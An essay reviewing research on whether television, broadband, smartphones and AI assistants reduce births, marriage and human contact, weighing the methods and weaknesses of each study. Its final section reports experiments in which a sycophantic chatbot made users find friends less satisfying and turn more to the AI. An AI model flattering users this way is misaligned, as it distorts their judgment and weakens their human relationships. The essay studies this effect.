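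Like Brazilian novelas, the internet can change what people hope for. In *Shifting partnership ideals with online technologies among unmarried women in India*, Pesando, Sarkar and Kornrich (2025) surveyed unmarried women who had partners and lived in cities across twenty Indian states. Those who went online daily had less traditional views about choosing a partner, the importance of marriage and marrying for love. The association was stronger among highly educated women, and among those who had their own internet access rather than a shared device.

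The survey questioned each woman only once, so the association may arise because women who already held modern views were keener to go online. Pesando and colleagues try to address this by using geographical differences in digital access, and they argue that the effect is causal. But they measured opinions, and in a country where parents help to make most marriage decisions, a woman's ideals may change long before they affect her marriage, or may never affect it.

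### Clubs, meetings and political parties

Effects on social life may matter even if births do not change, and the evidence that media displace social activity is stronger than the evidence that they reduce births. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, studied more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, Indonesia. Mountains block television signals, so two villages at a similar distance from a transmitter can receive different numbers of channels. Each extra channel was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio and about 7% fewer social groups. People in villages with better reception took part in fewer social activities, such as informal savings groups, and said they trusted others less.

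Better reception doesn't seem to have made village government worse. Olken found that it affected neither discussions in village meetings nor how much money went missing from a road-building project. The main doubt is whether mountains change village life in other ways. A ridge that blocks a signal may also make it harder to reach a market or a town, so the comparison has to account for a village's location as well as its reception.

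Studies of broadband and community life have produced conflicting results. In Britain, connection speed long depended on a home's distance from its telephone exchange, and engineers had laid out that network in the 1930s, decades before the internet. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, combined these distances with surveys that followed the same people over many years. Once broadband had spread, people with faster connections became less active in civic life. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange reduced participation in political parties by about 19%.

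Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann (2014), in *Surfing Alone?*, found no such loss in Germany. They followed changes in the same people's lives as they gained broadband. They also used a gap in broadband access in East Germany, where the state telephone company had installed a type of fibre-optic line in some areas in the 1990s. The lines later turned out to be unsuitable for ordinary broadband, which left many households there without fast internet for years. People with broadband access were no less socially active than people without it, and on some measures, including children's social activities, they were more active.

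The results may differ because the studies cover different periods. The German study covers the early years of home broadband, when people used it mostly for email, news and search. The British data extend into the years of streaming and social media, which can fill a whole evening. The German study may also have missed a modest decline, because its estimate relies on one region's faulty cables and is imprecise. The British result is probably the better guide to the effects of recent internet use, but it is weak evidence about couples. Someone who stops going to party meetings may still see friends every weekend, and may have been unlikely to meet a partner there anyway.

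### Young men, games and pornography

Much of the worry about digital entertainment concerns young men. In the United States, hours worked fell by 12% between 2000 and 2015 among men aged 21 to 30, compared with 8% among men aged 31 to 55. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues asked whether better video games were part of the reason.

Men who lose their jobs have more time to play, so gaming may rise because work has fallen. Aguiar and colleagues used time diaries to estimate how much each leisure activity normally grows when people have more free time for any reason. Gaming and other recreational computer use grew much more among young men than their extra free time would predict. The researchers attributed the excess to improvements in the technology, and calculated that such improvements would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5%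 to 3.0%, or 38% to 79% of the gap between younger and older men.

The estimate of lost working hours comes from a model. No group of men received the new games before another, so there were no earlier and later groups to compare. If the model is wrong about how readily young men give up pay for leisure, the estimate is wrong too. Aguiar and colleagues did not test for effects on marriages or births. Women might be less willing to marry men who work and earn less, but that would need separate evidence.

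Malcolm and Naufal (2016), in *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?*, used American survey data from the early 2000s on men aged 18 to 35. They found that heavier internet users were less likely to be married, and that the association was stronger for men who used pornography. They argue that pornography is an easy substitute for one of the benefits of marriage.

The reverse is at least as likely, since single men have more reason to look at pornography than married men do. Malcolm and Naufal try to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect pornography use but have no other connection to marriage. Such factors are very hard to find. Religion, for example, discourages pornography but also encourages marriage. Their finding also seems to conflict with Bellou's finding that the internet raised marriage rates in the same country and partly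 the same years. Both could be right if the internet helped most people find a spouse while pornography kept some men from looking for one. If only one is right, it is more likely to be Bellou's, because comparing places over time is a better guide to cause and effect than comparing married men with single men.

### Why the results point in different directions

These results are compatible because a technology can affect different groups differently. Broadband can lower births by helping a seventeen-year-old avoid an unwanted pregnancy, and raise them by letting an engineer have a second child without giving up her job. It can also help a man of 28 in a small town find a wife, which raises marriages and perhaps births later on. A national average could therefore stay almost flat while the technology made a real difference to several groups, as may have happened in Germany.

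The effects also depend on what people were doing before. In a Javanese village, an extra television channel competed for time with savings groups and neighbours. In a British home in the 2010s, a faster internet connection competed partly with television, which had already drawn some people away from community meetings. The same number of hours online can therefore replace a great deal of human contact or hardly any.

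None of these studies concerns AI, and their figures can't simply be applied to it. They do suggest that hours of use will be a poor guide to how chatbots affect births. One man may spend an hour with a chatbot working out how to ask a colleague to dinner, while another spends it with an AI girlfriend. Television also showed the same content to everyone who tuned in, so researchers could record details such as how many children the heroine had. A chatbot produces different content for each user, so any influence it has on what people want from family life will be much harder to identify from that content.

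## Did smartphones lower birth and marriage rates?

Smartphones probably reduced births among teenagers, but the published estimates of how much are too uncertain to rely on, and the evidence for older women is weaker still. Of the two main studies, both from 2026, one follows the early sales of a single phone in the United States, and the other compares 128 countries and then uses hilly terrain to estimate the effect within the United States. Phones are a closer precedent for AI than television because people carry them everywhere and they show each person something different.

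### The iPhone's first four years

From 29 June 2007 to 10 February 2011, Americans needed a contract with the mobile network AT&T to use an iPhone. AT&T's fast signal covered all of South Dakota and none of Montana, so a person's chance of owning a working iPhone depended partly on where they lived. Myers and Hooper treat this as a natural experiment, comparing 914 counties where AT&T covered over 90% of the population at the end of 2010 with 1,399 counties where it covered under 10%. They leave out the 794 in between. Because pregnancy lasts nine months, they count 2008 as the first year the iPhone could have affected births.

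Between 2007 and 2011, teenage births fell by 26.0% in the covered counties and by 13.8% in the uncovered ones. Births to women in their twenties fell by 14.6% and 10.0% respectively. But on average, 66% of residents in the covered counties lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the uncovered ones. Births may have been falling faster in cities for other reasons, so Myers and Hooper adjust the comparison in two ways.

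The first method, entropy balancing, weights the uncovered counties so that, as a group, they resemble the covered counties in their shares of Black, Hispanic and urban residents and their Republican vote in 2008. The fullest version also adjusts for unemployment, poverty, household income and house prices, and for anything that affected a whole state in a given year.

The second method, synthetic difference-in-differences, weights the uncovered counties so that their births follow the same trend before the iPhone as births in the covered counties. If births in the covered counties were falling by 1% a year, for example, births in the weighted mix of uncovered counties would also be falling by 1% a year. If births later fall by 6% a year in the covered counties and by 4% in the mix, the method attributes the extra 2 percentage points a year to the iPhone.

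The table shows the estimated change in births, averaged over 2008 to 2011. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

| Mother's age | Entropy balancing | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| 25–29 | −1.0%* | −1.3% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% |
| 35–39 | −1.4%* | −1.3% |
| 40–44 | −6.4%* | −2.5% |

For young women, the synthetic method gives an effect about twice as large as entropy balancing does. Myers and Hooper trace the difference to 2006, a year before the iPhone went on sale, when births to young women in the covered counties began to fall relative to the others. Entropy balancing measures the later fall from the 2007 level, while the synthetic method measures it from a weighted average of the earlier years, including years when births in the covered counties were relatively higher. Myers and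 Hooper prefer the larger estimates.

### From counties to a national figure

Newspapers mostly reported a different estimate, that the iPhone explains 33% to 52% of the fall in the American general fertility rate. That estimate covers only the fall from 2007 to 2011, not the later decline.

To estimate the national effect, Myers and Hooper scale the estimated effect to each county's AT&T coverage, so that a county with half the coverage gets about half the effect. They add back the births the iPhone is estimated to have prevented and recalculate the national rate. At ages 15–19, for example, the rate fell from 41.5 births per 1,000 women in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011, a drop of 10.3. By the synthetic method, the 2011 rate would have been 34.4 without the iPhone, so the iPhone accounts for 3.2 of the 10.3, or 31%. By entropy balancing, the share is 21%. For all women aged 15 to 44, the rate fell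 by 6.2 births per 1,000, and they attribute between 2.1 and 3.2 of those to the iPhone.

The overall share is higher than the 20% to 35% for women aged 15 to 29 because it also counts the estimated additional births that women aged 30 to 44 would have had without the iPhone. Their birth rate hardly changed over these years, going from 50.4 to 50.8 per 1,000, but Myers and Hooper estimate that it would otherwise have risen to between 52.2 and 52.6. These missing births add to the iPhone's total even though there was no decline at those ages to explain. About half of women aged 15 to 44 are over 30, so the older group accounts for nearly a third of all the missing births attributed to the iPhone. The headline figure therefore depends partly on the estimates for older women, which are the least reliable in the paper.

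### Were the counties comparable?

The demographer Jennifer Dowd, in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, objects that AT&T's rollout was not a natural experiment, because the company built its network where customers were numerous and well off. Median household income was $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,300 in the others. Few rural counties resemble a city, so entropy balancing gives large weights to those that do. As a result, the 1,399 uncovered counties carry only as much information as 77 equally weighted ones (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). Chance local events in a few heavily weighted counties could therefore shift the estimate.

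Michael Cameron, on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, points out that the total fertility rate fell by 18% in large metropolitan counties between 2007 and 2017, and by 12% in rural ones. If the reweighting removes only part of the difference between urban and rural areas, the rest will look like an effect of the iPhone. Cameron also mentions that a slowdown in Hispanic immigration and wider access to the morning-after pill for 17-year-olds in 2009 may have affected cities and rural areas differently. The pill is the less likely explanation, because reviews cited in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) found that easier access leads more women to use it but does not reduce pregnancies.

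The recession is a bigger problem. It began in December 2007, and Dowd notes that the housing crash hit urban areas particularly hard. Myers and Hooper adjust for local economic conditions, but this works only if a given rise in unemployment reduces births by the same amount in a city as in a farming county. With entropy balancing, the full set of adjustments reduces the estimated fall at ages 20–24 from about 6% to about 3%. If the differences they could measure account for nearly half of the original estimate, differences they couldn't measure may account for more of it. The synthetic estimate for teenagers barely changes after the adjustments.

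Myers and Hooper's main defence is a placebo test. Verizon and Sprint also offered fast mobile internet in 2008 and 2009, but neither sold the iPhone, and neither had an Android phone until late 2009. If births were falling anyway in places with good coverage, they should also have fallen where Verizon and Sprint had good coverage. Coverage from these networks "did nothing to births", according to *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), a ProMarket article by one of the two researchers.

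The results in the paper's appendix are more mixed. At ages 15–19, neither network shows an effect clearly different from zero. At ages 25–39, Verizon coverage is associated with about 3% to 5% fewer births, which Myers and Hooper accept must have some cause other than smartphones. They therefore rest their case on women under 25. But at ages 20–24, Sprint coverage is associated with 3.1% fewer births, compared with 4.2% for AT&T over the same two years. The apparent effect of a network without smartphones is thus nearly three-quarters as large as the supposed iPhone effect.

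The evidence is better for teenagers. In 2011, the first full year in which Android phones could have affected births, teenage births were about 8% lower in counties with Sprint coverage. In counties with Verizon coverage they were about 3% lower, which could be chance. The Sprint result fits the idea that smartphones reduce teenage births whichever network sells them, though 8% is a surprisingly large effect so soon after Sprint's first Android phone.

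Myers and Hooper also ran tests as if the iPhone had arrived in earlier years. The synthetic method does fairly well for young women. Entropy balancing does badly, because in five of the six age groups the largest effect it finds for an earlier year is bigger than the one it finds for 2008. Dowd adds that even a perfect result would not rule out the recession, since these tests use only data from before it. She suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts things that a phone can't cause, such as foreclosures. If it does, the recession is the likelier explanation.

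Myers and Hooper thanked Dowd in the comments under her article and promised a revision that would compare counties of similar population density, use more years from before the iPhone, and include a placebo test on urban and rural counties within the uncovered group. They called the first results reassuring. In late August 2026, their abstract on the National Bureau of Economic Research website still gave the original estimates.

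### Could so few phones matter?

Few people had an iPhone in these years. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple reason for skepticism about the iPhones/fertility link* (2026), puts ownership at 1.6% of American adults in 2008, 3.6% in 2009 and 5.5% in 2010. The phone also did much less than it does today. Dowd points out that it had no app store until July 2008 and that Instagram did not appear until October 2010. He also notes that the first model cost $499 plus at least $59.99 a month.

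Myers and Hooper offer a rough check for 2011. By then, 12.0% of women and 13.1% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone, or about 14% and 15% in places with AT&T coverage. If couples form at random, the share in which at least one partner has an iPhone is

1 − (0.86 × 0.85) = 27%

The estimated fall in births at this age in 2011 is 3.7% by one method and 10.1% by the other. If that 27% of couples accounted for the whole fall, their births must have dropped by between 14% (3.7 ÷ 27) and 37% (10.1 ÷ 27). For teenagers, the same calculation gives 40% to 56%.

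A drop of that size is large but conceivable. The estimates for the earlier years are much harder to believe. Averaged over 2008 and 2009, the synthetic method already gives a fall of about 6% in teenage births. Cowen's adult iPhone ownership rate for 2009 is 3.6%, or about 4.2% in places with AT&T coverage. If teenagers there owned iPhones at that rate, at least one partner had one in about 8% of couples, and births to those couples would have had to fall by around 70% to produce the 6% overall fall. At the 2008 rate, fewer than 4% of couples had one, so births could not have fallen by 6% even if none of those couples had a child. The estimates are plausible only if teenagers were much more likely than adults to own an expensive phone.

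Myers and Hooper reply that a phone affects people other than its owner. If a party doesn't happen because a few teenagers stay at home with their phones, their friends without phones don't meet anyone there either. This is plausible in a school where half the pupils have smartphones, but less so where one in thirty does. Cameron argues that these effects on other people would have to be implausibly large to explain the measured fall. On these numbers he is right about the early years, so some of the fall probably has another cause.

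Myers and Hooper find that the iPhone had nearly the same effect on births among married and unmarried women, and on first and later births. As Dowd notes, this is strange if the iPhone lowers births by keeping young people from meeting, but a recession might produce this pattern. Myers and Hooper also find no effect among Black women. They suggest that Black Americans may have been more likely to choose Android phones, or that their birth rates were already following a different trend.

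### The same break in many countries

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo study 128 countries rather than relying on one phone network. They date the arrival of smartphones in each country to the year the iPhone went on sale or the year mobile subscriptions passed 80 per 100 people, whichever came later. In the median of 19 rich countries, the teenage birth rate was falling by 2.2% a year shortly before that date and by 6.9% a year three to six years after it. In the full sample, the decline sped up from 0.9% to 3.3% a year.

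Teenage birth trends in other countries are good evidence against explanations that apply only to America. Australia avoided a recession in 2008 and 2009, yet its teenage birth rate went from roughly flat to falling by about 7% a year between 2007 and 2010. The trend also changed in countries with very different health systems and abortion laws.

It is weaker evidence for smartphones in particular. The iPhone reached almost all the rich countries in 2007 or 2008, so the 19 countries together provide little more than a single date. Anything else that spread through them at that time, such as better home internet or a change in attitudes, would fit the timing equally well. The dates vary more among the poorer countries, but the change there was smaller. In the 33 countries where mobile subscriptions were slow to reach the threshold, the decline sped up only from 1.2% to 2.5% a year.

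Hudson and Moscoso Boedo then compare age groups by subtracting the yearly growth in the country's overall birth rate from the yearly growth in births at each age. After smartphones arrived, births to teenagers fell further behind the overall rate, by about 0.9 percentage points a year. The figure was 0.3 points for women aged 20 to 24, and there was no change for women aged 25 and over.

The result shows that teenage births changed more than others, but the flat line for older women doesn't show whether smartphones affected their births. The method subtracts the overall birth rate from the rate for each age group. Women of 25 and over have most of the babies in a typical country, so they largely determine the overall rate, and the difference for them is close to zero whatever happens. If smartphones cut births by 3% a year at every age, all the lines would be flat, including the one for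 teenagers.

If smartphones mainly lowered birth and marriage rates among teenagers, they matter less for total population than the headlines suggest. Later marriage and childbearing would be most welcome in countries where girls often marry and give birth in their teens, since those who wait have more chance to finish school.

### Using mountains to estimate the effect

To better isolate cause and effect, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo study American counties. Simply comparing counties with good and bad mobile coverage could mislead, because companies build first where people are richer and live closer together. They therefore use the ruggedness of the land as an instrumental variable, or instrument, since towers and cables cost more to build in the mountains.

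Suppose 4G (fast mobile internet) reached 60% of homes in hilly counties and 80% in flat ones, and teenage births fell by 50% in the hilly counties and 60% in the flat ones. The flat counties had 20 percentage points more coverage and a 10-point larger fall in births. Dividing 10 by 20 gives an extra 5-point fall for every 10 points of coverage. The method uses only the differences in coverage that terrain predicts, so it leaves out those that come from wealth or demand.

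Across 3,084 counties, this method gives a large effect. An extra 10 percentage points of 4G coverage is associated with a fall in teenage births between 2003 and 2018 that is about 9.8 percentage points larger. For home broadband, the figure is 18.9 points. The two estimates are not independent, because both come from comparing hilly and flat counties, and each attributes the whole difference between them to a single technology.

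These estimates assume that terrain affects births only through connectivity. That is doubtful, because hills also make roads, farms and factories more expensive. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo find that rugged counties have clearly lower household incomes. When they control for income, the estimate shrinks by about 65% for 4G and 54% for broadband, which would leave roughly 3.4 and 8.7 points.

They nevertheless leave income out of their preferred analysis. They argue that fast internet can raise local incomes, so adjusting for income would remove part of the effect they want to measure. That is reasonable, but they also accept that hills held these counties back economically long before the internet. Adjusting for income in an earlier year, such as 2000, would account for this older difference without removing any effect of smartphones. They adjust instead for education and for the teenage birth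 rate in 2003, which probably accounts for some of the older difference. Also adjusting for religion and voting patterns makes little difference to the results.

The same instrument also implies that ten percentage points more 4G coverage raises the teenage suicide rate by 2.7 to 4.0 per 100,000, compared with an average of 13.9. Two counties 30 points apart in coverage would differ by more than half the average rate. An effect that large is hard to accept, and it suggests that terrain is picking up other differences between counties.

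A second approach follows each county over time, which removes any fixed difference between hilly and flat counties, and finds a far smaller effect. A ten-point increase in broadband lowers teenage births by 0.83% over four years. At that rate, the whole spread of broadband since 2007 would have reduced teenage births by about 4.6%, but they actually fell by around 70%. The effect of 4G is smaller still, at 0.07% per ten points, and disappears once the comparison allows cities and rural areas to follow different trends. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo reply that 4G reached cities first, so this adjustment removes nearly all the useful variation. They may be right, but then the data cannot be used to separate an effect of 4G from a difference between town and country.

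These small figures don't rule out a larger effect, because comparing counties with one another misses anything smartphones did to the whole country at once. If teenagers everywhere changed their habits together, the effect would show up only in the national trend.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo repeat the analysis for what they call England and Wales, though the local data cover 294 English authorities. The English figures count conceptions among girls under 18, including those that end in abortion. The rate fell from 41.4 per 1,000 in 2007 to 13.0 in 2020. It had been falling by 1.3% a year before 2007, and fell by 8.9% a year afterwards. The most useful part of the English evidence is that the American teenage birth rate followed almost the same path, even though the two countries have very different health systems.

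The local English estimates are much less convincing. A ten-percentage-point increase in 4G coverage is associated with about 5.7% fewer conceptions over four years, roughly eighty times the equivalent American figure for births. Two of the four yearly effects have the wrong sign. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo had no coverage data before 2017, so they assumed that coverage had risen in a straight line from zero in 2013. British networks launched 4G around 2013, so it cannot explain why conceptions began to fall faster five years earlier.

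### Less sex, or more contraception?

American teenagers are conceiving less often, and are not simply ending more pregnancies. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo report the following rates per 1,000 women.

| Age | Pregnancies, 2007 | Pregnancies, 2020 | Abortions per 100 pregnancies, 2007 | Abortions per 100 pregnancies, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–17 | 38.1 | 11.3 | 29 | 30 |
| 18–19 | 119.2 | 49.7 | 25 | 28 |
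| 20–24 | 168.8 | 102.9 | 23 | 24 |

Some of these births may only have been postponed. Women born in 1975 had an average of 2.16 children each. Those born in 1990 had an average of 1.62 by age 33 and would have about 0.38 more at today's birth rates for older women, for a total of about 2.0. On these figures, the younger women are on course to have fewer children as well as to have them later, but the drop is much smaller than the fall in yearly birth rates suggests.

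Fewer conceptions could mean that teenagers have less sex or that they use more contraception, and only the first would support the idea that phones keep them apart. The two main surveys show different trends in sexual activity. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use a survey of high schools, in which the share of students who were sexually active fell from 35.0% in 2007 to 27.4% in 2019. Myers and Hooper use a household survey, in which the share of women aged 15 to 19 who had had sex in the past month was about the same in 2002 (24%) and 2017–2019 (25%). Over the same period, the share of them who had used contraception the last time they had sex rose from 84% to 94%.

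The household survey is probably the better guide. Myers and Hooper note that the share of schools taking part in the other survey fell from 81% in 2011 to 40% in 2023, and that more and more students leave the questions about sex unanswered. Dowd also cites research finding that contraception contributed more than abstinence to the decline in teenage births from 2007 to 2012. Phones may have contributed to that decline by making it easier to find out about contraception, which is a very different explanation from lost human contact.

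There is more evidence of a decline in sex among adults. In the household survey, the share of women who had had sex in the past month fell from 75% to 61% at ages 25–29 and from 75% to 65% at ages 30–34. In another survey that Myers and Hooper cite, the share of men aged 18–24 who had had no sex in the past year rose from 19% in 2000–2002 to 31% in 2016–2018. Most people form couples at around these ages, but the iPhone study finds only small effects on births to women aged 25–34.

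### Time with friends

Young Americans spend less time together than they used to. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo use time diaries, in which people account for every minute of one day. Among 15- to 19-year-olds, face-to-face socialising as a main activity fell from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019. Myers and Hooper use the same diaries but count all time with a friend present, outside work and class. By that measure, time with friends fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024 for the same age group, from 107 to 49 at ages 20–24, and from 65 to 34 at ages 25–29.

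Between 2003 and 2019, teenagers' leisure time at a computer, including social media and games, rose by 74 minutes a day, from 22 to 96. Over the same years, their television time fell by 80 minutes a day, from 152 to 72, and their time socialising fell by 30. Most of the new computer time could therefore have replaced television rather than time with friends.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo point out that not every shared activity declined. The share of high-school students who play on a sports team was 56% in 2007 and 57% in 2019, but the share of final-year students who saw friends in person at least twice a week fell from 50% to 35%. They argue that phones replaced unplanned time together, and they explain the speed of the change with a tipping model, in which each teenager goes wherever the others are. They also find a correlation of 0.97 between teenagers' daily minutes of socialising and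 the teenage birth rate, but two series that both fall steadily for twenty years will nearly always be closely correlated.

The timing doesn't fit the iPhone study well. Dowd notes that time with friends was fairly flat between 2008 and 2011, when the iPhone is supposed to have reduced births. Myers and Hooper tried to test the link directly by comparing people in places with more and less AT&T coverage. They estimate that full coverage reduced teenagers' time with friends by 20.5%, but with so few diaries, a result that large could easily be due to chance. One of them concedes in the ProMarket article that the study "proves the iPhone moved births, not exactly how".

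The best evidence that phones reduce the time people spend with each other comes from a deactivation experiment that Allcott and co-authors published in 2020. This is a randomised study in which existing users are paid to stop using a product for a time. According to Myers and Hooper, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks spent more time with family and friends offline. Because the people who gave it up were chosen at random, differences in personality or income can't explain the result.

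Still, an experiment like this can't show what would happen if everybody stopped using Facebook. When one person quits, their friends may still be busy on it, which would make the measured effect too small. The person may also miss invitations sent only through Facebook, and might see more of people if everyone quit together. Four weeks is also too short to affect whether people find partners, and the experiment did not measure births.

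### Marriage and young men's work

Among men aged 21 to 30 without a college degree, about 32% were married in the mid-2000s and only 21% by the late 2010s, according to VerBruggen's *Is High Speed Internet the Reason You're Not Married?*. The share who had a job or were looking for one also fell, by 3.2 percentage points. In their second study, *Disengaged*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) argue that the decline in marriage explains part of this fall in labour force participation.

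Married men are 8 to 11 points more likely than single men to be in the labour force. If the married share of men falls by about ten points, men's participation should fall by about one point (10% of 10), roughly a third of the actual decline. For women, a fall in marriage should raise participation, since married women are less likely than single women to do paid work.

To test whether mobile internet contributed to the fall in marriage, one study compares areas that had 4G early with areas that got it late, based on coverage in 2013. Among men who came of age after 4G arrived, those without a degree were less likely to be married in the areas that had it early. Men with degrees showed no such pattern, which is evidence against the explanation that marriage was declining faster for everyone in the cities where 4G came first. However, jobs for less educated men may have deteriorated more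 in those cities, making these men less attractive as husbands. The men were also young, so some may simply marry later.

Using time diaries, VerBruggen reports that single men's extra hours alone with screens replaced television and time with friends, but hardly any work. This conflicts with the study of video games by Aguiar and colleagues, in which better games directly reduced the hours young men wanted to work. In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's account, screens affect work only indirectly, by making marriage less likely.

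That account requires marriage to make men work more, but men with good jobs may also be more likely to marry. *Marriage and Work Among Prime-Age Men*, by Blandin, Jones and Yang, finds evidence of both. Men increase their hours around the time they marry, and in the paper's model of working life, falling marriage rates account for about half of the decline in prime-age men's hours over recent decades. That estimate comes from simulations, so it depends on the model being right about why men work more when they marry.

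### Phones also bring couples together

Phones probably also bring some people together, since many couples now meet online. Bellou's research suggests that home broadband raised marriage rates by giving people more potential partners, and dating apps could extend this effect.

The number of couples who meet online doesn't measure how many extra couples online dating creates. Two people who met through an app might otherwise have met at work or through a friend, or each might have married someone else. If apps mostly replace introductions by friends, they could become the usual way to meet while the number of couples falls.

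Dating apps seem to change who pairs up with whom. Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, find that dating websites on desktop computers made American couples less alike in education and employment. Mobile dating also made them less alike in employment, but more alike in race. The researchers' explanation is that the technology makes searching easier and offers more candidates, but also changes how hard it is to judge them. More choice can therefore help people find a better match or leave them searching for longer.

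*Wide and Shallow* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) proposes that digital technology encourages many weak connections and crowds out the few deep ones that need regular time in person. In its model, this leads to fewer partnerships, more divorce and fewer children. If this is right, someone could meet hundreds of possible partners through their phone and still be less likely to settle down with one.

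Dating apps may also help explain why the estimated effects are largest among teenagers. As Hudson and Moscoso Boedo note, the main apps are for adults only, so they do little to help a sixteen-year-old whose friends stay at home with their phones. A woman of 28 may also go out less, but the apps may give her another way to meet someone.

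## Does using AI reduce contact with other people?

When regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks in mid-2026, they saw other people more often and felt slightly less lonely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 Americans to stop for either two weeks or one day. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI displaces human contact, though the effect is small and based on self-reports. Experiments that gave people a chatbot have mostly found little change in their social lives.

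### Two weeks without AI

To take part, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to stop for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT histories for messages sent from other devices. Everyone answered surveys before and during the two weeks, along with short daily questionnaires.

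The table gives the effect of the longer break in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people usually differ from one another. Estimates with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Fourteen days without AI, compared with one |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14* |
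| Social interactions, from daily reports | +0.15 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | +0.13* |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | −0.05* |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 |

If loneliness follows a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. The rise in in-person interactions is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The p-value for loneliness implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero.

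Zhao and colleagues also report that people spent more time socialising. They base this on a gap between the groups that widened from day to day, since the average difference over the whole period could be due to chance. The evidence that people had more frequent contact is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spent more hours on it. Participants' mood and general well-being did not change, and they worked about as much as before.

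Two weeks after the break, 442 people answered another survey. Those who had stopped for fourteen days were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. The gap was larger than during the break, but both estimates are imprecise and the true effects may be the same.

### Help that people no longer ask for

Few participants were giving up an AI companion. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that participants had been asking AI for help that they would otherwise have sought from other people. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken doesn't call her mother to ask, and so misses the rest of the conversation they would have had.

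Participants' accounts partly support this. Some described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. The idea that AI replaces requests for help from other people also fits what participants used it for. But only 7.7% of the answers about changes in social life mentioned turning to people in place of AI. By comparison, 18.8% described seeking more company, 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions, and 42.3% reported little or no change.

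Differences between users also suggest that AI displaces contact more by changing habits than by taking up time. People who had held a ChatGPT account longest gained the most from stopping. The heaviest daily users did not, as they should have if time were the main factor. Long-term users may have got out of the habit of asking others, although people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

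Estimates that multiply hours of AI use by the contact lost per hour could be badly wrong, because a thirty-second answer from an AI can replace a half-hour phone call, while an hour of debugging with AI may only replace a longer stretch of debugging alone. Unlike television in Java's villages, an AI assistant could reduce contact while saving its users time.

### Knowing which group you are in

Participants necessarily knew they had given up ChatGPT, so those who expected the break to make them more sociable may have looked harder for signs that it had. The control group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem, but people who stop for two weeks still have more reason to expect a change than people who stop for a day.

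After the break, the treatment group in Zhao and colleagues' study reported using AI considerably less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, the two groups' recorded use did not clearly differ. The reports may still be right, because the data are noisy and cover only one assistant. Participants may instead have overstated how much the break had changed them, and there are no records to check their reported loneliness against.

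One reason to take the social results seriously is that participants did not also report better moods or greater well-being, as they probably would have if they had simply wanted to please the researchers.

The result describes only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week. People whose jobs depend on AI, or who rely on it for comfort, may refuse. Those who accept may value it less, or may already suspect that they use it too much and would benefit from a break. The effect on everyone else could be larger or smaller. Participants also earned an $80 bonus for keeping to the fourteen-day break, compared with $5.71 for the one-day break, and the larger payment could have led them to view the study more favourably.

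More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than the treatment group (14%), but adjusting for this gives similar estimates. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the longer break had used AI during it, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

The experiment may also understate the effects of a whole society using AI. If a participant asks a colleague for help, the colleague has an extra conversation too, but nobody surveyed the colleagues. Participants' friends also carried on as before, as do the friends of people who quit Facebook on their own.

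### When the AI is too agreeable

AI could also make people less satisfied with the company of others without changing how much time they spend with them. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five studies with 3,075 people. The longest study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot in twelve conversations, while the others had no such conversations. Some of the chatbots were sycophantic, and others stayed neutral or challenged the user's reasoning.

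After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral one. They spent just as much time with others as the other group did. They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, and were almost as inclined to do so as to turn to close friends and family.

The researchers explain this by saying that friends seemed worse by comparison. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot did not feel clearly less understood by the people in their lives, but the chatbot came much closer to making them feel equally understood. They rated humans only 0.13 points higher than the AI on this measure, compared with 0.56 points among participants with the neutral chatbot.

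A separate experiment with 592 people shows how this might start. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. Someone who feels that way may not ring the friend at all. But the experiment measured only expectations, and the three-week study found no drop in time spent with others.

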